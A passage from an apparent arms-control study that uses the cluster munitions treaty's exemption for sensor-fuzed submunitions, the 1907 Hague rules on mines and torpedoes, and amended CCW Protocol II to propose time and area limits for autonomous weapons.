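In "Pre-emptive strike on border-massing forces", Beta's army is spread along 30 to 40 km of border. Its armoured vehicles stand along treelines and in fields, its command posts share sites with civilian structures, and its supplies pass through several villages. Alpha wants to strike before an offensive begins, and one option is a weapon that keeps watch and attacks units as they disperse.

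Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the CCW negotiating text of early 2026 would limit such weapons to a "defined perimeter". A line around the whole border strip would qualify. If the strip is 35 km long and, say, 5 km deep, it covers 175 square kilometres. Even at the density of similar vehicles in the desert, which is surely too low for farmland, a weapon would have about 2 of them within its area if active for one minute and about 15 if active for an hour. At ten times that density, it would have about 155 in an hour.

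Alpha could instead designate ten squares with sides of 500 m, each around a group of vehicles that observers have recently seen, and let the weapon search each for one minute. At the desert's density, the expected number for all ten squares is 0.08. At ten times that density it is 0.8, which is too many by the standard used here, so Alpha would need smaller squares, a narrower profile or a person to check each group. Using separate squares also lets planners leave out the villages, so that nobody treats vehicles in several hamlets as a single objective.

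This works only while the vehicles are parked. A moving vehicle crosses a 500 m square in about 26 seconds on average. Once Beta's units start to disperse, Alpha can either track them individually or observe them again and draw new squares. The persistent weapon is attractive because it avoids both, but it does so by continuing to search after the information that justified the area is out of date.

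In the compendium's scenario about an air-defence strike in the city of Beta Prime, a mobile missile launcher and its radar move through narrow streets and transmit only briefly. In the favourable variant, several sensors consistently place the launcher within about one city block, and few civilians are nearby. In the adverse variant, rooftop antennas and broadcasting equipment transmit on overlapping frequencies. A third, uncertain variant includes decoy transmitters.

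Suppose that the block is 100 m square and that only 0.1 objects per square kilometre could be mistaken for the launcher, a hundredth of the town's figure for ordinary vehicles. The expected number of wrong candidates is then 0.01 after one minute of searching, reaches the allowance of 0.1 after almost nine minutes, and is 0.7 after an hour. If ten antennas per square kilometre look like the radar, the block holds an expected 0.1 of them at the start, which uses up the whole allowance and leaves no time to search.

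In the favourable variant, a few minutes might be defensible as regards mistaken identity, but the risk to people nearby remains. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask what could keep the proportionality assessment valid until immediately before each strike. For a street with commercial traffic, the answer is probably a person who can see the street.

One option in the scenario is to hit the launcher while it drives to its next position. The one-block limit would fail here because the launcher leaves the block within seconds. To keep the launcher inside, the area would have to grow every second, taking in more vehicles, antennas and people. If Alpha's sensors can follow the launcher through the streets, Alpha has a track and no longer needs the area. If they lose it, the weapon should wait for a new position report instead of searching the city for something that looks like a launcher.

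## One submunition, one target: the rule in the cluster munitions treaty

A sensor-fuzed submunition, a small munition that a shell or bomb releases in the air, looks for a vehicle for only a few seconds in a circle about 200 m across and destroys itself if it finds none. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 governments adopted in Dublin in May 2008, bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions but exempts those that meet five technical criteria. One of the five is that each submunition engages a single target. The exemption is a rare case of a treaty distinguishing between acceptable and unacceptable weapons that find their own targets.

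### From release to strike

*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services, describes how these weapons work. They all follow much the same sequence, though the details differ between models.

1. A gun crew fires a shell, or an aircraft drops a bomb, towards a place where the crew expects to find vehicles. At a set point in its flight, usually a set height, the shell or bomb releases its submunitions.
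2. A parachute or small wings slow and steady each submunition, which spins as it falls.
3. The sensors look down at an angle, so the spot they observe runs round in a circle. The circle shrinks as the submunition descends.
4. A computer compares what the sensors detect with a stored target profile. In the newer BONUS shell, an object must match in heat and also in shape, which a laser measures. The submunition ignores anything too high, too low or too wide.
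5. If an object matches, the warhead shoots a metal slug down at it at more than 2 km per second.
6. If nothing matches within a set time or above a set height, the submunition destroys itself. If that fails, a battery runs out and the submunition can no longer fire.

The German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS are artillery shells with two submunitions each. Jenzen-Jones gives a search area of 35,000 m² for SMArt and 32,000 m² for BONUS. BONUS covers its area in less than four seconds. SMArt stops searching at a set height. The US CBU-97 bomb and the CBU-105, the same bomb with a guidance kit, each release ten canisters, and each canister throws out four warheads called Skeets. Each Skeet searches its own patch and destroys itself after eight seconds or at about 15 m above the ground, whichever comes first.

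The BONUS figures are consistent with each other if the submunition's sensors look down at 30° from the vertical, as those of the US SADARM do. An area of 32,000 m² is a circle with a radius of about 100 m, which the sensors would observe from a height of about 175 m. BONUS falls at 45 m/s, so it would reach the ground 3.9 s later. The slanting distance from that height to the edge of the circle is about 200 m, which is also the warhead's published range.

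The submunition's falling speed and its warhead's reach therefore keep the search short and the circle small. These are physical limits, like the limit a homing missile's fuel sets on its flight.

### The five criteria

Article 2(2) defines a cluster munition as one that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. According to the treaty text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that has all of these characteristics:

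1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kg.
3. Each submunition "is designed to detect and engage a single target object".
4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

A self-destruction mechanism, fitted in addition to the main fuze, automatically destroys the munition. Self-deactivation is a backup in case self-destruction fails. It makes the munition inoperable by irreversibly using up a part the munition needs, such as a battery.

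A munition that fails even one criterion is banned. Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* (2023), a survey by the campaign against these weapons, lists a 152 mm shell used in Ukraine that holds only eight submunitions. The low number does not exempt the shell, because these are ordinary fragmentation submunitions that do not detect targets.

The exemption's stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The area a weapon affects is different from the area it searches. France's old F1 shell scattered 63 bomblets of 244 g over 10,000 to 18,000 m² and could hurt anyone in that area. A BONUS submunition searches about twice as much ground but strikes only one point in it.

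Neither purpose concerns who chooses the target. The exemption also does not limit how much ground a submunition may search or what kind of object it may engage. It sets no maximum time before the submunition must destroy itself, although the law on mines does set periods for self-destruction.

### Who wanted the exemption, and who objected

John Borrie, a UNIDIR researcher, followed the treaty negotiations at first hand. His *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won* (2008) explains that they began in February 2007, when 46 states meeting in Oslo committed themselves to banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The drafts then dropped that qualifier and covered every munition with explosive submunitions unless the text excluded it, so states that wanted to keep a weapon had to show why it should be excluded.

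A loose group that called itself "like-minded", mostly military allies of the United States, wanted several exclusions from the ban. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom were especially active. One of their main worries was that the treaty would ban sensor-fuzed weapons that they owned or hoped to buy. Many developing countries and states affected by cluster munitions, among them Costa Rica, Indonesia and Lebanon, wanted no exclusion for explosive submunitions. Other participants nicknamed them the "teetotallers".

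Some of the like-minded states argued that a self-destruct device was enough to make a submunition acceptable, and cited the M85, a bomblet that has such a device in some versions. In December 2007 the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, Norwegian People's Aid and an independent explosives expert presented a report on the M85 that combined test data with surveys from southern Lebanon, where Israel had used it in 2006. Borrie judged that the report showed comprehensively that such bomblets should not count as acceptable. After that, submunitions had little chance of being exempted just for having a self-destruct device.

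Norway led the campaign for a ban but supported an exclusion for SMArt and BONUS. Borrie (2009), in *Unacceptable Harm*, traces the weight criterion to the Norwegian defence scientist Ove Dullum, who thought it would simplify the definition and close loopholes. French military advisers heard him mention the idea at a conference in Wellington in February 2008 and saw that it might let France keep APACHE, a weapon for attacking runways. They also wanted to keep BONUS. A French review had concluded that most of the country's cluster munitions were of limited use and that BONUS could partly replace them.

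The New Zealand ambassador Don MacKay led the talks on the definition in Dublin. In open meetings, he questioned delegations about the humanitarian effects of each weapon they wanted to exclude, and he often asked an explosives expert for a technical assessment. His proposal at the end of the first week had criteria for the number of submunitions, single targets, self-destruction and self-deactivation, but not for weight. Norway had proposed the weight criterion, with support from France and the Cluster Munition Coalition, a campaign group, and it came back in the second week.

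The Coalition's negotiators argued for making the exemption as narrow as possible rather than removing it. Some of the Coalition's own campaigners at first accused them of conceding too much, and many supporters of a total ban felt uncomfortable negotiating a clause they opposed in principle. The result was a compromise between states that wanted to keep particular shells and states that wanted no exemption, which helps explain why the criteria fit those shells so well.

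MacKay's proposal included a limit in space that the treaty leaves out. It required each submunition to "locate and engage a point target within a pre-defined area", whereas the treaty's wording is "detect and engage a single target object", with no mention of an area. The earlier wording would not have settled much by itself, but it would have given later lawyers a reason to ask who had to define the area and how large it could be, since it specified neither.

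### Five munitions against the criteria

Jenzen-Jones applies the criteria to five munitions and finds that all five meet those on engaging a single target, self-destruction and self-deactivation, so the outcome depends on the number and weight of the submunitions.

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Exempt from the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155, German shell | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
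| BONUS, Swedish-French shell | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |
| SADARM, US shell | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes |
| CBU-97 and CBU-105, US bombs | 40 | 3.4 kg | No, too many and too light |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D, Russian bomb | 15 | 17.3 kg | No, too many |

How the treaty classifies the US bomb depends on which parts count as submunitions. Its manufacturer, Textron, does not regard the Skeets as submunitions. If the ten canisters were the submunitions, the bomb would not be a cluster munition under the treaty, because each canister weighs 29 kg and the definition covers only submunitions under 20 kg. Jenzen-Jones rejects this reading because the canister's function is to release the Skeets, while the Skeets are designed to function by detonating. This argument is convincing, but the dispute shows that parties to a treaty can disagree even about how to apply a numerical limit.

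The criteria apply to the whole munition, so the same submunition can be lawful in one carrier and banned in another. Jenzen-Jones considers a Russian rocket with five SPBE-D submunitions exempt, although the bomb with fifteen is not. This assumes that the Russian submunition has a self-deactivating feature, which he has not been able to confirm. Ten BONUS submunitions are legal in five shells but would be illegal in one aerial bomb.

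The single-target criterion is hard to apply because it can be read as covering only what the sensor looks for, or also what the warhead hits. The Skeet's warhead forms sixteen smaller slugs around its main one, which widen the area in which it can hit unarmoured vehicles and people near the target. Jenzen-Jones counts the Skeet as designed for a single target but notes that it may hit several. If the criterion also covers what the warhead hits, the Skeet probably fails, and a submunition with one slug passes.

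### The combat record

US forces first used SADARM in Iraq in 2003. They fired 108 shells and claimed to have destroyed 48 vehicles. Each shell holds two submunitions, so that is about one vehicle for every four or five submunitions. The others may have found nothing and destroyed themselves, missed, struck a vehicle that was already burning, or failed. Human Rights Watch photographed at least one that had failed. The US Army had already stopped buying the shell in fiscal year 2000, largely because of its cost and unreliable submunitions.

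In April 2003, US aircraft dropped 16 CBU-105 bombs, carrying 640 Skeets in total, on Iraqi vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge on the way to Kirkuk. That is one bomb for every 250 m of ridge. The air controller who had asked for the bombs said that within five minutes they destroyed more than 16 ordinary bombs would have, and that the weapon had a "zero dud rate". Both claims appear in material from the manufacturer, and Jenzen-Jones states that evidence from real use contradicts the second.

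Part of that evidence comes from Yemen. Cluster Munition Monitor records that Saudi Arabia, which has not joined the convention, used cluster munitions there between 2015 and 2017. In 2015 Human Rights Watch documented a Skeet lying near al-Amar. A Skeet that lies intact on the ground has neither found a target nor destroyed itself. It may still be less dangerous than an ordinary dud, because a Skeet arms only after its canister has spun up and released it. Specialists who had handled unexploded submunitions from this bomb told Jenzen-Jones that these submunitions were "orders of magnitude safer" than other types. Another risk is that armed groups will reuse duds. A Russian SPBE submunition failed in Syria in October 2015, and the armed group Jabhat al-Nusra published a video on reusing such duds.

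These finds prove that failures happen, but give no failure rate, since nobody knows how many submunitions landed in the same places and worked.

Neither SMArt nor BONUS had seen combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in October 2021. Ukraine has since received both from Western states, and its forces have released videos that appear to show them destroying Russian vehicles. These videos are poor evidence of reliability, because nobody has much reason to publish shots that found no target or hit the wrong one. Cluster Munition Monitor's list of the types used in Ukraine up to mid-2023 includes no sensor-fuzed munitions. This is expected, because the convention doesn't count SMArt and BONUS as cluster munitions, but it means the best-known public record of cluster munitions leaves out the exempted types.

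### A single target and the chosen target

Suppose a crew designates one tank in the example town, and a BONUS submunition comes down directly above it. The submunition searches a circle of 0.032 square kilometres. With 10 similar vehicles per square kilometre, that circle contains an average of 0.32 vehicles besides the tank, about three times the 0.1 that earlier sections treated as acceptable. In the desert, the average is 0.0003.

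The shrinking circle makes this worse because the sensors scan from the outer edge inward, so a submunition above the tank scans every other vehicle in the circle first. If it fires at the first match, it strikes something else whenever another similar vehicle is in the circle, which in the town is about 27% of the time. Each of those strikes meets the single-target criterion because the submunition detected and engaged one object, and the convention does not require that a person chose that object.

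The shell's second submunition also looks for a target. A crew that wants to hit one tank therefore fires a weapon that can hit two vehicles, and the convention would allow a weapon that can hit up to nine. The rule limits each submunition to one target object, but one human decision can cover all the submunitions.

The search lasts four seconds, but an artillery shell is in the air for about a minute. A vehicle that starts in the middle of the circle and drives at 15 m/s leaves it in less than seven seconds. By the time the shell arrives, a moving target will probably have left, and so will any other moving vehicles that an observer checked before the crew fired.

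The case is much better if the vehicles are parked and the crew has designated a group. If ten tanks stand in a field, observers have looked at everything within a few hundred metres, and nothing else there is something a submunition could detect as a tank, it doesn't matter which tank the submunition finds, because the crew meant to strike any of them. This is close to DoD's idea of a discrete group of targets that an operator has selected. It also fits the recollection of two senior US artillery officers that commanders in Iraq asked for SADARM instead of massed artillery fire against stationary vehicles.

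Even then, someone must have looked at the ground where the circle falls. If a shell may release its submunitions 100 m from the intended point, observers must have checked everything within 200 m of that point, which is four times the area of the circle. The convention sets no accuracy requirement. Jenzen-Jones points out that the CBU-105, which the convention bans, is the most accurately delivered of the munitions he assessed, while all three exempted shells are unguided.

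These weapons seem likely to cause less total harm than ordinary shells. A battery has to fire many ordinary shells to destroy a few tanks, and each one throws fragments over everything nearby. Two submunitions that each fire one slug will usually hurt fewer people, and Jenzen-Jones expects less harm to civilians than from other types of munition if crews use them with the same care. But the risk is distributed differently. The driver of a lorry 80 m from the aim point has a fair chance of surviving one ordinary shell, but if a submunition's sensors classify the lorry as a target, the submunition will aim at it.

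Newer sensors reduce this risk. Jenzen-Jones reports that they are better at telling military from civilian vehicles than older models still in service, which can do so only to a limited extent. To cut the town's expected number from 0.32 to 0.1, the sensors would have to reject about two thirds of the vehicles that count as similar in the example. That may be realistic for a shell that measures both heat and shape, if the crew is targeting tanks and the other vehicles are vans.

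A few seconds and a 100 m radius can be enough to preserve a person's choice if the person has chosen stationary vehicles and knows what else is in the circle, but not if the target is a moving vehicle in traffic.

Today's shells search a small circle for a few seconds, but the treaty requires neither limit. A carrier could release eight 5 kg drones, each of which flies around for half an hour and then dives into one vehicle. If the drones had electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation, the carrier would seem to meet all five criteria. A lawyer could object that the criteria are meant to avoid indiscriminate area effects, and that a weapon that searches a whole district defeats this purpose. But the objection might fail, because a drone that strikes only the vehicle it dives on does not have the kind of area effect that worried the negotiators.

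The exemption is therefore weak evidence that states have already accepted machine selection of targets. They accepted particular shells that search a small circle for a few seconds, in a negotiation about scattered bomblets and duds.

### Counting parts or counting failures

The number and weight criteria have the practical advantage that anyone with a sample and a set of scales can check them. An inspector does not need the manufacturer's test data and can check the weapon before anyone uses it.

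The United States, which did not join the convention, tried a limit on unexploded submunitions instead. A 2008 Department of Defense policy required any cluster munition that US forces used after 2018 to leave less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017), the CBU-97 and CBU-105 met this standard. Both still fail the convention's test.

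A limit on the failure rate looks more sensible, since duds injure people after a war, but it is expensive to check. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% fail, a tester needs about 300 submunitions in a row to work. At two submunitions per shell, that takes 150 shells, which would have cost $7.5 to 9 million at the price of $50,000 to 60,000 each that a US memo estimated for SMArt in 2002. The result would hold only for the test conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the failure rate varies with factors including soft ground, trees, air temperature and the age of the munition. For cluster munitions in general, it reports that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2 to 5%, while clearance teams frequently found 10 to 30%.

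The American standard had two further weaknesses. A US law that used the same 1% figure for exports counted only submunitions that failed "after arming", so a Skeet that crashed with its canister before arming would not count as a failure. The Department of Defense also withdrew the requirement in November 2017, about a year before it was to take full effect, and allowed commanders to use less reliable munitions in extreme situations. A treaty rule is harder to withdraw, whether or not it works by counting parts.

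The convention requires each submunition to have an electronic self-destruction mechanism but sets no minimum rate at which it must work. At a meeting of experts in 2007, the ICRC had warned, in a statement Borrie quotes, that states should judge self-destruct features by how they function in actual use as well as by their design. The M85 was the obvious example of the difference. The negotiators dealt with the problem indirectly, by limiting a munition to nine heavy submunitions. This keeps the number of possible duds low even if the electronics often fail, whereas the F1 shell could leave up to 63.

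Seen this way, the number and weight criteria have a purpose. Jenzen-Jones quotes a critic, McGrath, who argued in 2009 that neither can be shown to prevent area effects or reduce the danger from duds. This may be true of a single submunition, since a 5 kg dud is no safer than a 3 kg one. But a shell has room for only a few submunitions of more than 4 kg, so the weight criterion also limits their number. The exact values remain arbitrary, since skeets slightly heavier than 4 kg would make a single canister of four lawful with almost no change in the danger to people below. The limits also have a drawback, because it takes twenty BONUS shells to deliver as many warheads as one CBU-105, and each additional shell may miss.

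Neither test covers what happens when a submunition destroys itself. Jenzen-Jones asks whether the warhead still fires its slug in the normal way, and what happens if it is pointing somewhere else at that moment. If it does fire, the self-destruction that ends the search can also send a slug into something nobody chose as a target.

Neither test would count a strike on the wrong vehicle as a failure. A submunition that explodes on a school bus leaves no dud, so it improves the score under the 1% rule, and the bus is a single target object under the convention. The US export law addressed the choice of target more directly by also requiring buyers to use the munitions only against clearly defined military targets and never where civilians are known to be present. But that requirement is a promise about use, which nobody can check by examining the bomb.

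Treaty drafters could add a maximum search area and a maximum search time for each submunition while keeping the advantages of counting. Limits of 35,000 m² and ten seconds would probably accommodate the existing shells. An inspector could calculate a submunition's search area and time from its speed of descent, the angle of its sensors and the range of its warhead, much as the BONUS figures were checked above. The imagined carrier with its eight drones would then exceed the limits. The inspector still could not tell from a shell whether anyone will look at the ground to be searched before a crew fires it.

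## Time limits in the law of mines and torpedoes

The cluster munitions treaty sets no maximum time for a weapon's search, but the law on mines has set maximum times since 1907. Hague Convention VIII, agreed at a peace conference that year, covers contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and torpedoes. The U.S. State Department publishes the text, whose first article forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them";
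- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark.

Only drifting mines have a limit in hours. An anchored mine may stay dangerous for as long as its cable holds, and the cable confines it to an area, as a geofence would. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

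The one-hour limit starts when the crew loses control of the mines. Italy first proposed counting from the moment of laying, but a later draft changed this. The final wording resembles the time limit proposed above for moving targets, which runs from the last human judgement. But the convention does not define control, so a crew might claim to control mines that it could only see.

### Why an hour

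Both sides laid mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and hundreds drifted into the open sea. *Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, an early commentary on the convention, quotes the Chinese delegate's estimate that 500 to 600 of his countrymen had died on fishing boats and coastal vessels. Britain proposed to ban unanchored mines altogether. Captain Castiglia of the Italian navy wanted to let them stay live for an hour because they might save a weak ship from a stronger pursuer.

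An hour is long enough for much of that use. If the pursuer is 10 nautical miles behind and sails at 20 knots, it reaches the mines after half an hour. In a one-knot current, a mine drifts less than 2 km in an hour, so the time limit also limits the area in which it can do harm. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of an expert workshop, likewise describes the one-hour limit as a way both to let warships escape and to protect innocent shipping.

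Negotiators also knew that the limit was technically possible. Castiglia and a British captain explained to the committee how to make drifting mines harmless soon after laying. The British navy no longer used such mines, so Britain gave up little by accepting the rule. The German admiral Siegel objected that mines that worked for only an hour were useless to a weak force that was fleeing. Germany then offered to ban drifting mines for five years, but only 15 of the 44 delegations voted for this, and the committee kept the one-hour limit.

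The draft would have let navies lay anchored mines outside the permitted coastal waters if the mines became harmless within two hours of being abandoned. The British delegate, Sir Ernest Satow, called this impracticable, and the committee deleted the provision by 28 votes to none. The convention obliges states only to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time". An anchored mine may have to guard a harbour for a whole war, so a limit of a few hours would have made it useless.

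Limits on where mines could be laid failed too. The draft would have confined anchored mines to within three nautical miles of the coast, or ten miles off naval ports. Siegel replied that a defender might need to mine the waters near a blockading fleet 20 miles out. The committee approved the three-mile rule by 15 votes to 11, but later kept only provisions supported by more than half the delegations. This left only a ban on mining an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". As the commentary points out, a navy can avoid that ban by claiming another purpose.

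The one-hour limit therefore succeeded for a weapon whose military use ended quickly but which remained dangerous to others. Limits on area, by contrast, would have kept navies out of waters where they expected to fight.

### Thirty days, then 120

The 1996 amendment to the CCW's protocol on mines set numbers for land mines. Its Technical Annex, in the United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), covers anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off. Mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must have both a self-destruction mechanism and a self-deactivation feature as a back-up. The annex permits these failure rates:

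- at most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days;
- at most one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

| Time since 1,000 activated mines landed | Most that may still work |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 1,000 |
| 30 to 120 days | 100 |
| After 120 days | 1 |

If 100 of 1,000 mines survive the first stage, the back-up has to disable 99 of them to reach 99.9% overall. Mechanisms that work 90% and 99% of the time are therefore enough, provided that they fail independently. A bad production batch that weakens both would break this assumption.

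How long people are at risk can also be measured in mine-days. A thousand mines that work for 30 days give 30,000 mine-days. The 100 that may remain active until day 120 add 9,000. The one mine that may remain after that would have to stay active for almost 25 years to add another 9,000. Without any mechanism to disable them, the same thousand mines would give 365,000 mine-days in the first year alone, about nine times the 39,000 reached by day 120.

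Because the limits are proportions, the number of surviving mines grows with the number laid. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, US forces took more than 2.2 million land mines of all types to the Persian Gulf War of 1991. If an army laid that many and they only just met the 1996 limits, 220,000 could still work after 30 days and 2,200 after 120. Farmers would have trouble using the ground, since a deactivated mine looks the same as one that still works.

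Compliance with the annex is even harder to demonstrate than compliance with the American 1% limit on unexploded submunitions. For the same 95% confidence, a tester would have to wait 120 days and find that about 3,000 mines in a row had become harmless. Testing the back-up mechanism separately takes only about 300 mines, but assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. The annex regulates how states design and construct mines but does not prescribe a test.

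The annex's numerical limits cover only anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines that aircraft or artillery deliver need comparable mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and must stop working when they no longer serve their military purpose. This standard is tied more closely to the reason for the attack than a numerical limit is, but an inspector cannot measure it. According to a United Nations document, a coordinator in the CCW talks later circulated provisions on anti-vehicle mines that he thought could win consensus. The numerical limits still do not cover these mines.

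The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*. A clause also let states postpone the requirements for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. The Dutch Treaty Database includes a declaration by Belarus under this clause.

### A fence instead of a timer

The protocol lets hand-laid anti-personnel mines stay active indefinitely inside a marked perimeter, provided that military personnel monitor it and fencing or other means effectively keep civilians out. The army must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take responsibility for maintaining these protections and later clearing the mines. Outside such a perimeter, hand-laid mines must meet the same 30-day and 120-day limits as scattered ones.

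An intermediate rule applies to mines that throw fragments in one direction, in an arc of less than 90 degrees. Troops may use them without a fence or the self-destruction and back-up features for at most 72 hours, if the unit that placed them stays right beside them and monitors the area to keep civilians out.

| Control of the ground | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Marked, fenced and monitored | None, but clearance before the army leaves |
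| Unit beside the mine, monitoring but no fence (directional mines only) | 72 hours |
| None required | 30 days, with a back-up by 120 days |

A guarded fence can replace a timer because it keeps civilians out of the mined area, though neither gives the mine any information about the person standing on it.

The fence is fragile because it depends on people continuing to guard it. If enemy action drives the army out, the protocol releases it from the duties to guard and clear the area for as long as compliance is impossible. The mines remain, and they may have no timers. Forces that capture the ground must protect civilians from them "to the maximum extent feasible", but they may not know where the mines are. A self-destruct timer would have kept running after the guards left. An army that expects to lose ground would therefore do better to use both a fence and timers, although the protocol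 requires only one.

### How the limits failed in practice

The Gulf War, which preceded the 1996 numbers, was an early test of self-destructing mines. GAO concluded that their effect was unknown. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the US watchdog group POGO, contrasts a reported dud rate of 0.01% for these mines with rates of 7% and over 10% in other government studies. Among 1,000 mines, the first rate would probably produce no duds, while the others would produce about 70 and more than 100.

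The Department of Defense objected that GAO's draft had confused mines with other unexploded munitions and so implied too high a failure rate. The protocol, like the US export law on cluster munitions, does not count weapons that never armed. Even a true failure rate of 7% among activated mines would meet the 30-day limit, and compliance would then depend on the back-up mechanism.

Controls on space also failed. POGO's summary repeats a concern that US troops had not always reported, recorded and marked areas containing self-destructing mines or duds. Self-destruct timers do not protect soldiers who drive into such an area before the timers run out.

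At sea, the evidence is harder to interpret. Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, lists incidents in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An Estonian cargo ship sank near Odesa in March 2022, allegedly after a drifting mine hit it. That September, a mine that had allegedly broken loose damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Russia blamed Ukrainian mines that had come off their cables. Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift, and had earlier said that Russia seized some Ukrainian mines in Crimea in 2014.

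Under the convention, those anchored mines should all have become harmless once their cables broke. If the reports are right, some did not. Nobody has established whether the disarming mechanism was missing, had failed or had been disabled. Nobody has established who laid the mines either, and a limit built into a weapon is hard to enforce when nobody admits to owning it.

The convention also has limited legal force because it applies only if all belligerents are parties. Plotnikov counts 28 ratifications, none by Russia. Russia fought in the First World War from its first days, so the convention did not formally bind anyone in that war. Chatham House regards its rules as customary law, which would bind every state. Plotnikov doubts this of the convention itself but accepts that the principles behind it are customary. The lesson for drafters is to avoid a clause that releases every party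 when one belligerent has not joined.

### An hour or a month for a weapon that searches

A mine stays where it is or drifts slowly, so the area it threatens does not grow much with time. In the desert of the running example, an anti-vehicle mine covering a strip 3 m wide would meet about 1.2 similar vehicles in 30 days if they drove at random. A weapon that searched a 1 km square for the same time would meet about 500. In the town, a mine on open ground would meet about 1.6 vehicles an hour, so a month would be far too long there without a fence.

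Even in the desert, the mine reaches the earlier allowance of 0.1 vehicles in about 62 hours. The month is tolerable only because the mine stays in one place, so an army can record its position, put up signs and warn residents, who can then walk round it. Signs cannot help people avoid a munition that may strike anywhere in 100 square kilometres.

The one-hour limit for drifting mines also carries over poorly to flying weapons. In an hour, a mine in a one-knot current drifts less than 2 km, while a Harpy at its top speed of 185 km/h covers 185 km. If the Harpy's sensor saw a strip 1 km wide, it would search 185 square kilometres. That area would contain about two similar vehicles at the density of the desert and about 1,850 at the density of the town. A Harpy looks for radars, not vehicles, but a weapon with a broader target profile could fly just as far.

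A drafter could instead start the time limit when control is lost, as in 1907, and make its length depend on the area the weapon can reach. The drafter could also carry over the permitted failure rates, with a second, independent mechanism in case the timer fails. A fence could replace the timer for a fixed gun on a military base, provided that it encloses everything the gun can hit. For a weapon that searches a square 10 km on each side, the fence would be 40 km long even without a margin for the warhead's reach.

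Some lawyers would exempt weapons that can tell targets apart. Chatham House reports that mines "capable of discrimination" need not become inactive when they break loose, since they should attack only legitimate targets. The exemption is reasonable for a mine that reliably recognises a type of warship. But such a mine could still attack after the war has ended or when a ferry is beside the warship, so it needs a time limit for those cases.

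The torpedo rule may be the most useful precedent for a weapon that follows one designated object. It requires no estimate of traffic or current, because the weapon must become harmless as soon as it misses the target the crew aimed at. A homing torpedo that passes its target may turn round and search again, so a modern version of the rule would have to define a miss. One definition would be that the weapon has lost the track of the designated ship and cannot re-establish it within the allowance for a gap in tracking. It would then have to become harmless, even if another warship were in front of it.

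## Writing the limits into directives and treaties

The law on mines sets its limits in figures, such as one hour for a drifting mine and 30 days for a scattered one. The rules that governments and the ICRC have drafted for autonomous weapons also restrict duration and area, but none contains a figure. These rules differ in whether they are binding, who must set the limits, and what the limits must achieve.

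### The ICRC's wording and the Pentagon's

The ICRC (2021) recommended binding rules with "limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use" of autonomous weapons, partly to enable human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack". A reviewer can therefore test a proposed limit by checking whether it leaves the commander a specific attack to judge. If a commander activates a weapon for eight minutes over the desert square with 1 km sides, the weapon will probably encounter only the designated vehicle, and the commander can judge an attack on it. In the same time over a square of that size in the town, the weapon would encounter about a hundred similar vehicles, and the commander would have no specific attack to judge.

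The ICRC took a stricter position when it reissued its position paper in December 2025. In 2021 it wrote that autonomous weapons "should" be regulated, but it now writes that new rules "must" strictly constrain them. The limit on scale now explicitly includes the number of engagements a weapon can undertake.

In August 2026 the ICRC commented on a draft from the Geneva talks. It wanted to keep the existing detail on human control and add two of its own proposals, a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people and a restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. The restriction would affect the running example more than any time limit, because nobody could send an autonomous weapon against the requisitioned truck for any length of time. The tank would remain a permissible target, and the commander would still need a time limit for it.

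US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires developers and testers to ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive is more specific than the ICRC's recommendations about what a weapon does when it reaches a limit.

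The directive's clause on time and area is weak because it holds the weapon to the commander's intention without requiring that intention to suit the surroundings. If a commander intends a munition to hunt trucks across the town for six hours, a munition that stops after six hours complies. Other parts of the directive would rule out such an order because they require users to act with care and follow the law of war. The directive also binds only the department that issued it, which can change it, just as it withdrew its 1% limit on unexploded submunitions. Because the White House ordered a review in 2026, a legal reviewer should check which version is in force.

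### Which weapons the Geneva text covers

From 2024 to 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised repeatedly. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. It includes systems whose target parameters are set by an operator.

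Without this addition, a government could argue that setting a timeout, a boundary and a target profile is itself human intervention. A weapon with the limits set out in the text would then fall outside the text's scope.

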